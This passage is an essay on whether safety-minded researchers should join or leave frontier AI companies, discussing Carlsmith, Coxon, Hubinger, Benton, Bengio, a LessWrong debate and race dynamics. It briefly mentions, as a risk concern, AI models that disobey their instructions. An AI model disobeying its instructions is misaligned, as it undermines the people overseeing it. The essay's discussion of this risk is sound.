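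Whether a company that slows down alone will fall behind less cautious rivals, as people usually reply, depends on the size of its lead. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for two, it delays the frontier by two months and stays ahead. If it pauses for six, it delays the frontier by only three months, and a rival leads for the rest of the pause. A company in second place delays the frontier very little by pausing, though it may reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry.

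So the objection is right about short slowdowns by a leader. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and remained at the frontier. The reply is right about slowdowns of a year or more, but it is easy to misuse, because an executive who is asked to wait only two weeks can also give it.

### Joining a company that may do harm

A researcher with a job offer faces a smaller version of the same choice. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic write the document on how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that the work suits his skills and could matter a great deal as models become more capable than people. He also wanted to see how frontier companies work, after years of writing about them from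 a distance.

Carlsmith acknowledges a serious doubt about the job itself, since most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He answers that a model could also do great harm by following badly written instructions, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear.

He thinks Anthropic is probably net positive, but is less sure than he would like. A frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models and publishing alarming results with unusual credibility. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals, and thinks this work outweighs the company's contribution to the race. The AI industry without Anthropic looks worse to him, though he adds that anyone imagining it should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

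Carlsmith also says the answer doesn't settle whether he should work there. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer does, so someone who joins a net negative company should expect to do harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He thinks some safety researchers do good at companies that are much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he names Evan Hubinger among those whose work at Anthropic seems right to him.

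This distinction is sound because one job's effect can differ from the company's. But a safety researcher who uses it has to count all of the job's effects, including how much a respected researcher's reputation helps the company recruit, reassure customers and persuade governments. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that people would not take his move as an endorsement.

He thinks the technology has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Unlike Amodei, he doesn't think medical and economic benefits justify the present risk. He thinks the only possible justification is that somebody else will build it anyway. His case for Anthropic therefore depends on his predictions that rivals will go ahead unless someone stops them all, and that Anthropic's leaders will do enough good with their position.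 He admits he is wary of any story in which the company does the right thing even when doing so would cripple its business.

One reader thought this fully justified not joining and was astonished that Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. The same reader complained that Carlsmith had overlooked a better option, campaigning for an international treaty that would restrain every company. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but he argues that a treaty would mostly give safety researchers more time, so somebody has to do the research. He also thinks company staff can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing evidence of danger. Both replies are reasonable, but they show that somebody should work at a frontier company, not that Carlsmith himself should. He discusses his own alternatives only briefly and says he isn't certain that he chose well.

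### A debate with assigned sides

In *Debate*, two LessWrong members, Ben and Lawrence, debated in 2024 whether it is ethical to work at AI capabilities companies. They drew their sides at random and spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments they could find, so their arguments don't reliably show what either of them believed.

Ben had to defend taking such jobs. He granted that it is normally wrong to work for a company that may cause human extinction, but offered four exceptions:

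- Someone may have a concrete plan for averting the danger. He thought even a 10 percent chance of success was enough if the person could explain how the plan would work.
- Someone may be able to limit the damage from inside, or resign so publicly that outsiders demand reform. His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI.
- A senior person may use the position to tell the world how dangerous the technology is.
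- In very dark circumstances it may be better for somebody opposed to catastrophe to hold power than for nobody to.

He was reluctant to rely on the last exception. If many people used it, opponents of the project could end up doing half its work. He suggested that opponents should supply less than 5 percent of an organisation's resources.

Lawrence had to argue that the jobs are unethical. He thought the average employee's direct effect was almost certainly harmful, and that money and status already attract too many people. Much safety work at these companies is ambiguous, and commercial pressure turns it into capabilities work. He allowed an exception for researchers who need access to a company's models or computers, have real freedom to choose their topics, and are unusually immune to peer pressure and money. But he thought almost nobody met all these conditions, partly because companies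 tend to hire agreeable people, and that those who didn't could do useful research elsewhere.

After questioning each other, they agreed that joining can be right in principle but rarely is in practice. They guessed that of the thousands who had joined while citing safety, fewer than ten fitted any of Ben's exceptions. They still disagreed about alternatives. Ben doubted that independent organisations had room for all the companies' safety and policy staff, and thought most of those who left would take ordinary technology jobs. He didn't mind, because he thought a quiet life was better than helping to build something dangerous.

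Ben's exceptions depend on colleagues, the public or politicians responding to what one person does. Lawrence's case depends on companies using safety work for commercial ends, and on new employees giving in to pressure like everyone else. A commenter added a prediction neither had discussed, that a less careful company may win if safety-minded people stay away from the most careful one. The commenter compared this to the Manhattan Project, where many scientists feared a German bomb, and said they would have joined, given what those scientists knew. As the commenter acknowledged, Germany was in fact far from having a bomb, so the comparison also shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can lead careful people to build a weapon.

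### Four people who worked on AI, and what each expected of others

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, which is about as direct a contribution to capabilities as anyone can make. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to build superintelligence themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

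Coxon thought that trying to solve alignment in a hurry required extraordinary confidence that there was no better option, which he lacked. He believed the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more likely, but he feared a global race and thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models. His decision rests on the claims that companies and governments can still agree to slow down and that researchers make this more likely by speaking up.

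Later events give that claim some support. Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published his proposal the following weekend, but he cited events of the summer as his reasons, so he might have published it anyway. Still, if another engineer took over Coxon's work, his departure slowed Anthropic by very little, and the publicity was probably its largest effect. A less persuasive researcher, or the twentieth to resign, should expect a much smaller effect.

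Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, but called the risk from current models low. He stayed at Anthropic, and in his reply he defends the company's efforts but doesn't say what he expects to happen if he leaves. Stanciuc thinks the two men see the same trap, in which stopping gives the lead to whoever worries least, and disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to continue. Hubinger's position is right only if Anthropic's leaders use his team's findings even when they are commercially inconvenient, and if a replacement would probably do the job worse.

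Joe Benton worked for Hubinger on Anthropic's safety team until late August, when he left to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes colleagues who want to do the right thing but feel that less conscientious people would take their places. He thinks companies could restrain themselves together if they had legal protection and enough political support, and he would count even keeping progress at its present pace as a success. But he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. His decision to move depends on the claim that independent checks will change what companies do and what the public demands.

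Benton's claim is easier to test than the others. If METR's staff find serious faults and companies fix them or delay a model, he was right. If companies ignore the findings or limit what evaluators can see, outside access may do little except make the companies look trustworthy.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October, Bengio (2026) asks safety-minded employees to leave these companies altogether. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes gives way to preparing the next model for sale. He rejects the claim that the United States must beat China to self-improving AI, and each company's similar claim about its rivals. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely, so who builds it first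 matters less.

In the worked example, Bengio is denying that the careful leader's 10 percent differs from the careless leader's 20 percent. If both figures are 50 percent, a careful newcomer gains nothing by leading. But his advice also depends on what happens inside the companies after people leave. If the most worried tenth of a safety team leaves and the company replaces them with people who object less, its models could become more dangerous. His appeal makes most sense if those who leave do more good elsewhere, or if enough of them leave together to make the company change course.

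### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who accept that the race will happen and focus on making their own work safe. Unlike a weather forecast, this prediction is partly about the behaviour of the people making it.

Suppose a frontier company has 1,000 key researchers. 300 would refuse to work on a dangerous project whatever the others did, 300 would never refuse, and the other 400 would refuse if they expected at least half of their colleagues to do so. If the 400 expect only 300 refusals, they keep working, and if they expect 700, they refuse. Either expectation proves correct. An observer could therefore find that "it's happening anyway" is true every time without learning whether the work was inevitable.

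Open letters and public resignations can help here by showing people what their colleagues think. Schulman said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The same reasoning applies to voters. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from that October in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This is some evidence against the assumption that the public would never support a slowdown, although people can favour a slower pace in a poll without accepting its downsides.

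Carlsmith gives the best reason not to rely too much on this. Some developers openly intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint won't influence them. In the example, if 600 of the 1,000 researchers would never refuse, at most 400 could, which is fewer than half, and those 400 are right to expect that they will fail. The important fact is how many people's choices really depend on what others do, and each of them can find that out only by asking or by seeing others commit themselves.

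### Who gains from believing it

The belief that others will build AI anyway is convenient for anyone who wants to build it. An ambitious researcher can use it to justify taking an interesting and very well-paid job, and a founder can use it to justify raising billions. Bengio says he fell into motivated reasoning for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

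Companies have similar incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself because limits on the pace of progress can protect the company that is already ahead.

People who oppose the companies have interests too. Bengio needs researchers for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Amodei cites METR, Benton's new employer, as an example of the evaluators he says every company should let in. None of this refutes what they say, but it is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's sincerity.

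According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right about the race. Carlsmith tried to limit his bias in advance by arranging his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, though he expects some to remain.

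If four developers each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. A founder who would dismiss a rival's argument that others will build AI anyway should want stronger evidence than good intentions before relying on the same argument.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Anyone who joins a company intending to leave if it behaves badly is making a prediction about their own later conduct, as Professor Procrastinate does when he accepts a book review. Suppose that joining is worth 2 units if the company behaves well. There is a 50 percent chance that it will cross a line, and then staying does 10 units of harm while leaving promptly brings the total to zero. If c is the chance of really leaving, the expected value of joining is

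0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 × (1 − c),

which is positive only if c is above 80 percent. By the time the company crosses the line, the employee may have a mortgage, unvested shares and friends on the team. There will also usually be a reason to wait for the next, clearer violation.

Ben suggested two ways to raise c. New employees could publish their red lines before they start, and could appoint three outsiders to review their position every quarter, promising to resign if two of the three told them to. He added that if a company refused to hire someone on these terms, nobody should work there. Lawrence doubted that many people would make such promises or keep them, but he and Ben agreed that somebody could test the idea by trying it.

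Companies' own promises have a poor record. The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate. That possibility was just as obvious when Anthropic made the pledge, so it should have either included that exception or not made the pledge. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But he names no event that would show this, and Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

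It is also uncertain how much control outsiders have over a company. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he dropped out of the race. Another replied that, as of November 2024, an independent trust controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats, so investors could not dismiss him directly. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first.

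A useful condition for leaving describes something that other people can observe, such as the company releasing a model after its evaluators advised against it, or refusing to join a verified slowdown that its main rivals have accepted. Carlsmith, for example, says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if Anthropic keeps him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. Joseph Rotblat's reason for working on the atomic bomb implied when he should leave, and he asked to do so once Germany had given up its bomb project. Similarly, someone who joins an AI company only because its rivals are more reckless should leave if the rivals slow down and the company does not.
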